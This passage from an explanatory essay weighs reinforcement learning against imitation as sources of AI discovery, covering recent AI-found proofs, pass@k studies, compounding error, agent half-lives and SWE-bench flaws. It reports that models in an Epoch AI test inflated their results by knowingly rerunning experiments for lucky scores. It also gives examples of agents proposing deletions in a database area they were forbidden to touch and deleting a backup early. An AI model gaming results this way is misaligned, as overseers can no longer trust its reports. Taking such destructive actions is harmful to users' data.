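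The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return the same number of outputs, each computed by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. You can check a counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Random variation with a good checker therefore can't fully explain the discovery, and something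 must have directed the search towards a tiny part of the possibilities.

More is known about how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that speeds can become infinite, or "blow up", under a smooth outside force. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work. A computer also checked the proof. The best evidence for pretraining's role is Pachocki's observation that solutions to open problems began to appear when OpenAI's loss reached about 0.76. OpenAI's reasoning models also go through extensive RL, but the public record doesn't separate its contribution from the rest.

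The origin of the proof's main idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force.

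The most recent result, from 2 December, is on the invariant subspace problem. A bounded linear operator transforms the points of a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions, and the problem is whether every such operator maps some smaller closed subspace (other than the one containing only zero) into itself. Anthropic's five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, constructs an operator that doesn't. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The checkers helped to establish the result, but whether they also helped to find it and how many failed arguments came first are separate questions.

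In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) objects to claims of AI discovery in general because outsiders can't search the training data to check whether a finding is new. This is a weak objection to the novelty of a theorem that solves a famous problem open for decades, since specialists would almost certainly have known of a published solution. It is a stronger objection to claims that the ideas in the proof are new, as the argument over Navier–Stokes shows.

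Both camps can cite these results as support. People who put human data first can say that models learned their mathematics from human writing, and that no search from scratch has come close to solving these problems. Sutton can say that the systems also tried many approaches, tested them and kept what worked, which is what he says discovery requires. The results count against the view that starting from human data prevents discovery, but they don't refute Sutton's argument of June 2026, because these systems weren't the kind he was criticising.

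### Comparing a model before and after RL

A more direct way to find out where an ability comes from is to test the same model before and after RL. Researchers usually do this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over all the problems. To estimate it for one problem, they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

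where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, there are 120 ways to choose three of them, and 56 of those contain no correct answer. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is nearly 100%, because with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. After RL, it might have a 90% chance of solving six of the problems and no chance of solving the other four. This raises its pass@1 to 54% but lowers its pass@256 to 60%.

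Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. Its scores on those problems changed like this:

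| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On 821 similar problems not used in training, RL training raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the base model hadn't. The base model also assigned the RL-trained model's reasoning about the same probabilities as its own likelier answers.

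A large k makes lucky guesses a problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems the models had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model gave at least one sound argument for five problems out of six, and the RL-trained model did so for four out of six. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing isn't a serious concern because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

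Yue and colleagues partly blame pretraining. When RL starts from a pretrained model, most attempts stay close to what the model already tends to write, and those that stray further are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Sutton describes a similar lock-in among researchers. But Yue and colleagues say that without pretraining, the model would almost never find a reward. They suggest longer interaction with an environment as a remedy, citing Silver and Sutton. In their tests, imitation did better than RL. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, even when both were allowed many attempts per problem.

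These results don't show that everything an RL-trained model can do was already in the base model in any useful sense. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so in principle it could produce almost any proof. But this is useful only if the proof would turn up in a practical number of samples.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how small the changes made by RL can look. RL raised a 4-billion-parameter base model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. In a hybrid of the two models, the base model wrote the answers, but the RL-trained model's preferred token replaced its own wherever their top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model does, recovered 35%. The hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems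 within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model, because it kept more of the base model's variety.

Small changes from RL can have a large effect. In an average answer of about 6,200 tokens, 4% is roughly 250 decisions, and each one affects everything the model writes afterwards. If a proof needs 30 good decisions and the base model makes each with a probability of 10%, it will find the proof once in 10³⁰ attempts. If RL raises that probability to 80%, the model will succeed about once in 800 attempts. RL can therefore make it practical to find a proof even when the base model could already produce every step.

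### When RL does add new solutions

In "ProRL" (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia challenged Yue's conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. GRPO keeps a model close to a reference copy, and they periodically replaced that copy so the model could move further from its starting point. On some tasks the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed however many times it tried. The improvement was greatest where the starting model was weakest, and pass@k at large k still fell on some mathematics tests. The starting model had already learned to reason by imitating R1, so the experiment doesn't show that long RL would work without imitation.

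In experiments like this, nobody can be sure what the pretraining data contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided the problem by inventing a language of symbols and pretraining a small model on nothing else. The language's rules replace strings with single letters. For example, "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", so the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a".

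After pretraining, the researchers used GRPO to train the model to reduce long strings to a target letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended on the final letter and the format, not on whether the intermediate steps were valid. They made the harder problems too long to solve one rule at a time, so the model needed shortcuts that were absent from the pretraining data, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest sets of problems, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model came to solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

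The researchers knew every rule, so they could check whether each shortcut was valid. RL first made the model better at single steps. After about 12,500 rounds of training, valid shortcuts that combined successive steps had become more common than single steps. A model trained to imitate its own successful attempts improved faster at first and then levelled off, and by then it had learned many invalid shortcuts. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including its mistakes. GRPO also compares successes with failures and discourages whatever is more common in the failures.

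Pretraining still mattered a great deal. When the pretraining data had few runs of consecutive reductions, RL never reliably found the shortcuts, even if the data contained as many reductions in total. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that RL builds procedures out of ingredients that pretraining provides.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The test included four difficulty levels that required shortcuts, each with 40 circuits. With 16 attempts per circuit, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at these levels. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per circuit. The RL-trained model also correctly used one simplification that it had never seen demonstrated and that its training had never required.

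The shortcuts are a modest kind of discovery, since the starting model might have solved many of the same problems with a larger token limit. But mathematicians do something similar when they turn a long argument into a lemma, which lets them build longer arguments without repeating it. The result is strong evidence that RL can do more than make a model repeat complete solutions it could already produce.

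Developers can also combine the two sources. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses RL to make the new reasoning reliable. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the teacher introduces the new reasoning, these results don't show what RL could find by itself.

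### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models can make discoveries in AI research, where ideas are tested by experiment rather than proof. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, to invent a better post-training method. Epoch AI compared the models' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it.

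On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% once Epoch AI adjusted for that. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Their reasoning shows they knew this would be misleading, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In Sutton's terms, the models had variation and a means of evaluation, but they retained results that scored better by chance.

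Newer models probably had the human paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the human method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and dropped it after several bad results. A shortage of ideas therefore wasn't the only obstacle, since both models had trouble implementing a known method.

This single test is not a fair measure of the models' ability to do research, because it compares them with a human method that succeeded and was published. Researchers whose ideas failed that year mostly didn't write papers about them. Owen and Bye also say progress has been exceptionally fast, and recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

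### Does mathematics tell us about the rest of the world?

Sutton warned Patel that mathematics is a special case, because the physical world has to be learned from consequences. Similarly, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) called AI's discoveries up to then, including AlphaFold's, "essentially computational in nature". The results of 2026 are far more impressive, but they are still computational because they are mathematics.

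In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks generative AI has mastered finding patterns and is quickly mastering formal proof, but has no mechanism for inventing an explanation when there is little data, as Einstein did with general relativity. The mathematical results are some evidence against a general inability to invent, since somebody or something had to think of the strange objects that serve as counterexamples. But a counterexample has to satisfy conditions that people have already written down, while a physical theory has to introduce its own concepts and then match observations.

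The reliability of a check matters as much as the resources it takes. Suppose again that one idea in 10,000 is good. A proof checker accepts the good one and almost nothing else. But if 1% of bad ideas wrongly pass an experiment, about 100 of them will pass along with the good one, so an idea that passes has only about a 1% chance of being right. Testing more ideas doesn't raise that chance, because false successes increase in the same proportion as real ones. The models in Epoch AI's test had a version of this problem and made it worse by choosing the luckiest runs.

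Repeating experiments reduces the errors, but it can require many people and a lot of time. Suppose an AI tutor proposes a new way to teach the Spanish subjunctive that would raise the exam pass rate from 60% to 65%. A standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would need about 1,500 pupils in each of two groups, and possibly a year of lessons. Testing 10,000 ideas this way would need 30 million pupils, whereas the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes could abandon a bad idea within minutes.

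Sutton is right that reasoning can't replace the trial, because nothing the tutor already knows implies how people learn the subjunctive. But a good first guess is more valuable when trials are expensive. A system trained on a century of research on language teaching might produce three ideas worth testing, which is few enough for a school to test them all.

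## Does skill learned from recorded behaviour hold up over long tasks?

An agent can copy an expert almost perfectly and still fail at a long task, because one wrong action can lead to situations that the expert never encountered and so never recorded. This is the best-developed theoretical argument that learning from a fixed dataset breaks down over long tasks. It comes from robotics and is older than modern language models.

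### How small errors compound

Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings almost never show a car with two wheels on the grass. When the program lets the car drift a little, the view is unlike anything in its training data, so it steers badly and the car drifts further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the chance that the imitator picks the wrong action in a situation the expert would normally meet. The task has T steps, and a bad step costs at most 1. A simple version of the argument goes like this:

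1. The chance that the imitator makes its first mistake at step t is at most ε.
2. After that it may never get back to a familiar situation. In the worst case it loses 1 on that step and on every later one, or T − t + 1 in total.
3. Adding this up over all the steps gives

expected loss ≤ ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

This is on the order of εT², so a task that is twice as long can cost four times as much.

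With ε at 0.01 and T at 100, the bound is about 50 steps. The exact figure for an imitator that never recovers is a bit lower. Its chance of still being on course after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so it can expect to spend

Σₜ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37

of the 100 steps off course. An imitator that recovered immediately after every mistake would spend εT steps off course, which is one. Halving the error rate without adding any ability to recover would only bring the 37 down to about 22.

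### Practising on the learner's own mistakes

The imitator can't recover because nobody showed it how. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert and train a first imitator on the recordings.
2. Let the imitator act, and note every situation it gets into.
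3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new imitator on all of it.
5. Repeat, then keep the imitator that does best in testing.

The expected loss is then about uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a good driver needs five steps to get the car back on the road, u is about 5, and the expected loss in the example above is about five steps instead of 37. If the car has gone off a cliff, the expert can't recover either, so u can be as large as T and the bound is as bad as before.

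The two error rates aren't quite comparable, because DAgger's ε is measured over the situations the learner gets itself into. A program that has to handle grass as well as road may make more mistakes per step. Even so, DAgger beat earlier methods in both a 3D racing game and Super Mario Bros.

DAgger learns from an expert's answers, without any reward. Those answers can't come from a static corpus, because the expert is responding to what the learner did. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that acting is important, but not their view that a learner needs reward. Reinforcement learning after pretraining gives a model similar practice, because each attempt puts it in situations its own actions created.

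Training on human text is also less limiting than training on recordings of a perfect driver, because the text at least describes how people recover from mistakes. Programming forums contain many posts by people who broke something and asked how to fix it, and a transcript of a Spanish lesson shows what teachers do when an explanation fails.

### When imitation escapes the penalty

In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that an imitator's loss need not grow with the length of the task at all. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for next-token prediction. Suppose a learner has n complete recordings of an expert and chooses among |Π| possible policies, or ways of acting. With probability at least 1 − δ,

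D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

where D measures how much the learner's sequences of actions differ from the expert's. If the whole task earns a score between 0 and 1, the learner's average score is at most D below the expert's. T doesn't appear in the formula. With a million possible policies, 10,000 recordings and δ at 0.05, D is about 0.06, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The result depends on several assumptions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. The number of possible policies must not grow with the length of the task, which usually means using the same network at every step. The score must stay between 0 and 1 however long the task is, whereas Ross and Bagnell let the loss add up step by step. The learner must also minimise the log loss, as pretraining does.

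The two results are compatible. Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step, ε, fixed as the task gets longer. In the newer result, that rate falls because longer recordings contain more examples. An imitator that goes wrong on 1% of steps would still do badly over 1,000 steps, but one that had learned from 10,000 complete recordings of a 1,000-step task should go wrong on far fewer than 1% of them.

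Complete recordings of the long tasks in this dispute are hard to get. People have recorded a huge number of short exchanges, but very few full years of somebody doing a job. There may not be 10,000 transcripts anywhere that each cover 200 Spanish lessons with one pupil.

The assumption about the expert is just as doubtful, since no model can exactly represent everybody who writes on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the penalty can return when this assumption fails. If the best policy available to the learner has a D² of 0.0001, next-token prediction may produce one whose D² is larger by a factor on the order of T. For a task of 1,000 steps, its D² would be around 0.1.

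Changing the loss doesn't help much. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can incur a penalty that grows in proportion to T, even if it consults an expert during training. Other methods avoid the penalty in theory, but the one the paper describes is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better, even for a simple class of models.

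These are worst cases, built to show what can go wrong. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that compounding error is a fundamental limitation of models that predict one token at a time. The theory supports the weaker claim that compounding error is a risk for imperfect models, and it doesn't establish how large that risk is for real models.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

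*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related failure that more recordings can't fix. In its simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that people open each box half the time and always win.

Now the model plays without being given the prize's location. It picks box 1 at random. In every recording where somebody opened box 1, the prize was inside, so the model assigns a 100% probability to having won, when the real chance is 50%. It has treated its own guess as an informed expert's choice, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

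The effect can persist even when the evidence is bad. In another example, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. At the start, a model that doesn't know gives each arm a 20% chance of being the best. It pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. There are two ways it could update its belief that arm k is the best, after pulling arm a and seeing the outcome o:

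own pull as evidence: P(k) · P(a | k) · P(o | k, a)

own pull as intervention: P(k) · P(o | k, a)

Once the five probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the first method raises the model's belief in arm 3 from 20% to 33%, even though that arm has just lost. The second lowers it to about 8%, which is correct. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated 20-pull runs of each method. Two of the three models that treated their own pulls as evidence got stuck mainly on a wrong arm, while all three that used the second method ended up mostly pulling the best one.

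Something similar can happen in conversation. A Spanish teacher who says "you found this hard last year" usually remembers the pupil struggling. A language model might produce the same sentence because teachers often say it, then plan the rest of the lesson around a difficulty the pupil never had.

To fix self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its own actions as interventions, which give it evidence about the world only through their effects. In training, an expert who knows the hidden facts watches the learner act and then reveals what the expert would have done. This method is very close to DAgger but is needed for a different reason. Getting better at predicting the expert makes DAgger less necessary, but it doesn't remove self-delusion as long as the expert knows something the learner doesn't.

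Recordings alone can't supply this training. If the expert opened box 2 and the learner opens box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Another recording that begins with box 1 may come from a game with the prize in a different place. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem.

They also say the delusion does little harm if observations soon reveal the hidden facts. For example, a pupil who says "but I only started this year" corrects the tutor at once. The danger is greatest when an agent works for a long time without informative feedback.

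### What success at long tasks requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what a competent agent must have learned. They considered environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where the agent can see everything and can get from any state to any other. They counted an agent as competent if, for each goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

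They prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out the rules of its environment. For an action that leads to a particular state with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals reveals P to within about 0.11, and one that can handle 501 reveals it to within about 0.03.

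The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a robot could choose between a goal that requires its grip to succeed at most six times in ten and one that requires at least seven. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely, so its choice is evidence of how reliable its grip is. With enough of these choices, an observer can closely estimate the probability that the grip succeeds. An agent whose decisions contain this much information has learned a world model, even if nobody designed it to have one.

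Richens and colleagues also prove, however, that a short-sighted agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities of different outcomes. It only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. A system could therefore do very well on one-step tasks yet have no world model to use on longer ones.

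The theorem applies however the agent was trained, so it can't show that one training method is better than another. If a system that began with imitation becomes competent at long tasks, it must have a world model, regardless of Sutton's view of that starting point. The theorem doesn't establish that predicting text is enough to reach that competence, or that the agent uses its model to plan.

The accompanying experiment is more encouraging for fixed data. Richens and colleagues trained agents on recordings of random actions in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on longer recordings could reach goals with more sub-goals, and the world models recovered from these agents were more accurate. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions. But the recordings showed the results of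 every kind of action, including stupid ones, and human text contains much less information about actions that no sensible person would take.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that choose partly at random. Partly random agents must also have learned about their environment, although their choices reveal it less accurately.

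### The half-life of an AI agent

For language models, researchers often start from the odds of getting every step right. If each step succeeds with probability p, an agent completes half its tasks of N steps when

N = ln 2 / (−ln p)

Suppose a task fails if any step fails, and each step succeeds independently 99% of the time. An agent then has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If the success rate per step rises to 99.9%, the agent has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A single-step benchmark would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, even though the agent could complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

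Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model with a constant hazard rate roughly fits the results of METR's tests on about 170 tasks, most of them technical. In this model, an agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of the task, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds.

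The constant-hazard model fit the data only roughly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, found that the task length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than for 50%, whereas a constant hazard predicts about three times. People also did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord says a constant hazard would put the 12-hour figure at 6.25%, but his formula gives about 0.4%, so the gap is larger than he suggests. He thinks people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he notes that mixing people of different abilities could produce a similar curve.

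Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate falls as a task goes on. A falling rate would improve agents' chances on long tasks, but Zhao shows that METR's success curves can't establish that it falls.

Differences in task difficulty can make an agent's failure rate appear to fall over time. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard one with probability 0.3. If half the tasks are of each kind, it completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. The agent appears to fail 40% of the time in the first hour and only 25% in the second, even though its failure rate on each kind of task stays constant. The same curve could even result from a failure rate that rises as each task goes on.

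Zhao then tested whether making a task longer makes its early steps harder. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists that the models had to read in the longer version. The same steps can therefore be harder in a long task than in a short one, even before the model makes a mistake.

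*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examined more than 10,000 runs by nine models. A constant failure rate per step fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, accuracy stayed close to perfect up to some task length and then collapsed. A constant rate is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it would be dangerous to rely on it when deciding whether an agent that does well on 50 steps is safe to use for 70.

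### Errors that breed errors

Wrong answers can also make later wrong answers more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, separates carrying out a plan from making one. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, told them which words to look up at each turn, and asked them to keep a running total. The models didn't have to plan anything or know anything new.

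Larger models kept the total right for more turns, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. The length of the input explained part of the drop, but models also made more mistakes when the conversation contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Making models larger didn't remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering greatly reduced it.

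Imitation is a plausible explanation. Somebody who got the first three sums on a worksheet wrong will probably get the fourth wrong too, so a good predictor of human worksheets should predict another mistake. When the model wrote the first three answers itself, it treats its own errors as evidence about the kind of writer it should imitate, which is a version of Ortega's self-delusion. The benefit of reasoning fits this explanation, since reasoning models have usually had reinforcement learning that rewards right answers rather than likely continuations. But reasoning also lets a model redo the sum, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training or the recalculation made the difference.

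### How failures change as tasks get longer

Real tasks also require planning and memory. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs of agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. As tasks grew longer, success rates fell gradually at first, then sharply. The sharp drop came after very few extensions on websites, and later on operating systems and databases.

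Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures into seven types, using a language model that agreed well with a human judge on a sample of 40 runs. Mistakes in planning and memory became dominant in longer tasks. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index there, even though the instruction is still in its input. In another, an agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data, so when the move fails there is no backup to restore.

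Wang and colleagues conclude that better base models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, but their evidence is thin. The performance curves cover GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both well behind the best models of late 2026, and comparing two models of similar age can't show what happens as models improve. They have better evidence that long tasks need particular skills, such as remembering a constraint, that single-step tests would hardly measure.

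Practice in the environment seems to help with some of this. In *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026), one model learns from recorded examples to set sub-goals, and a second carries them out. The second model starts from recorded data and then improves through online reinforcement learning. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, this system's performance held up better over longer tasks than that of two earlier designs. The designs also differ in other ways, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

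### How far accuracy and repair can go

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage. Its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain it would get from making a tenth as many mistakes and repairing none.

Models have become more accurate and better at recovering from mistakes. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for their 2025 paper and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. METR's measured time horizons have also grown, from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on newer tasks in November 2026. This growth should not have happened if compounding error set a fixed limit on systems that begin with imitation.

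For most tasks, then, the limit on skill learned from recordings is a matter of degree. This counts against Sutton's claim that imitation is the wrong place to start, but it doesn't show that recordings are enough, because the systems that improved had also practised on their own attempts. The theory supports that practice, since an agent needs to learn what to do in the situations it creates.

Tasks remain much harder when the expert acted on information that the recordings leave out, and more recordings of the same sort won't remove the resulting error. Tasks are also much harder when mistakes can't be undone or take a long time to show. For example, an AI language tutor whose pupil sits an exam every three months might make its lessons too difficult in January and teach about 50 of them before the exam marks show the problem.

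## What short benchmarks measure and what they miss

A ten-minute test would have missed that tutor's mistake, because it would have ended before the pupil began to struggle. Yet developers have mostly reported progress as an average score on hundreds of short, unrelated problems. Critics have long argued that such scores are poor evidence of general ability, and testers have responded by building much longer tests.

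### What separate test items leave out

In "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compare influential benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book. The museum supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Their examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, which researchers treated as measures of progress in vision and language as a whole. People who build a dataset have to choose what to include, often from whatever is already available. A high score on a benchmark is good evidence of performance on the tasks it contains, but a separate argument is needed to show that the score reflects a more general ability.

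In the usual benchmark format, each item starts afresh, so an agent never has to remember what a user told it last week. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, find that most evaluations still use relatively short, isolated tasks, although people want agents for projects that run over many sessions. An item also tends to end before a mistake can cause trouble, so an agent gets little credit for noticing and fixing one.

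Short benchmarks also come with a goal already chosen, so they don't test whether a system can choose one itself. This may be a large omission, because people have been slowest to hand over the choice of goals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers at OpenAI gave coding agents longer and more complex work between January and August 2026, but rarely used them for high-level planning.

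Short benchmarks are most misleading about how well an agent learns between tasks. Suppose two agents each do ten jobs for the same client. The first succeeds half the time throughout. The second starts at 10% but learns what the client wants and improves steadily to 90% by the tenth job. Both can expect to complete about five jobs, but the client would much rather keep the second. A benchmark that gave each job to a fresh copy would score the first agent at 50% and the second at 10%. Yao thinks this kind of testing is part of the reason AI kept passing exams and winning contests while the economy barely changed.

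A final score can also leave out how efficiently an agent worked. For *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had people map out the evidence needed for each of 191 tasks, such as auditing an expense claim, then checked in which steps an agent found any of it. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both got the right answer, but Sol found new evidence in two of its three steps and DeepSeek in two of its 15. Wasted steps cost little on a short task, but an agent that works like this for a week could use up its budget.

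### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Benchmarks also influence what developers work on. Between 2024 and early 2026, one of the most influential was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the issue was resolved. It then has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Some tests check that the change fixes the bug or adds the feature, and others check that it didn't break anything else.

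To make the problems fair, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates before it published the chosen 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers then routinely reported their scores on it when they released a model, and OpenAI used the scores in its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up on it that February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI looked at 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

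- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem, so a perfectly good fix with another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One problem described a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

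That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the record. To score much higher, it would need to guess the hidden requirements or already know them.

Some models had memorized answers to the benchmark's problems. The problems come from public software projects, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out, and correctly identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question other models about each problem. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a problem's identification number, reproduced the description and the human-written fix, including line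 numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes.

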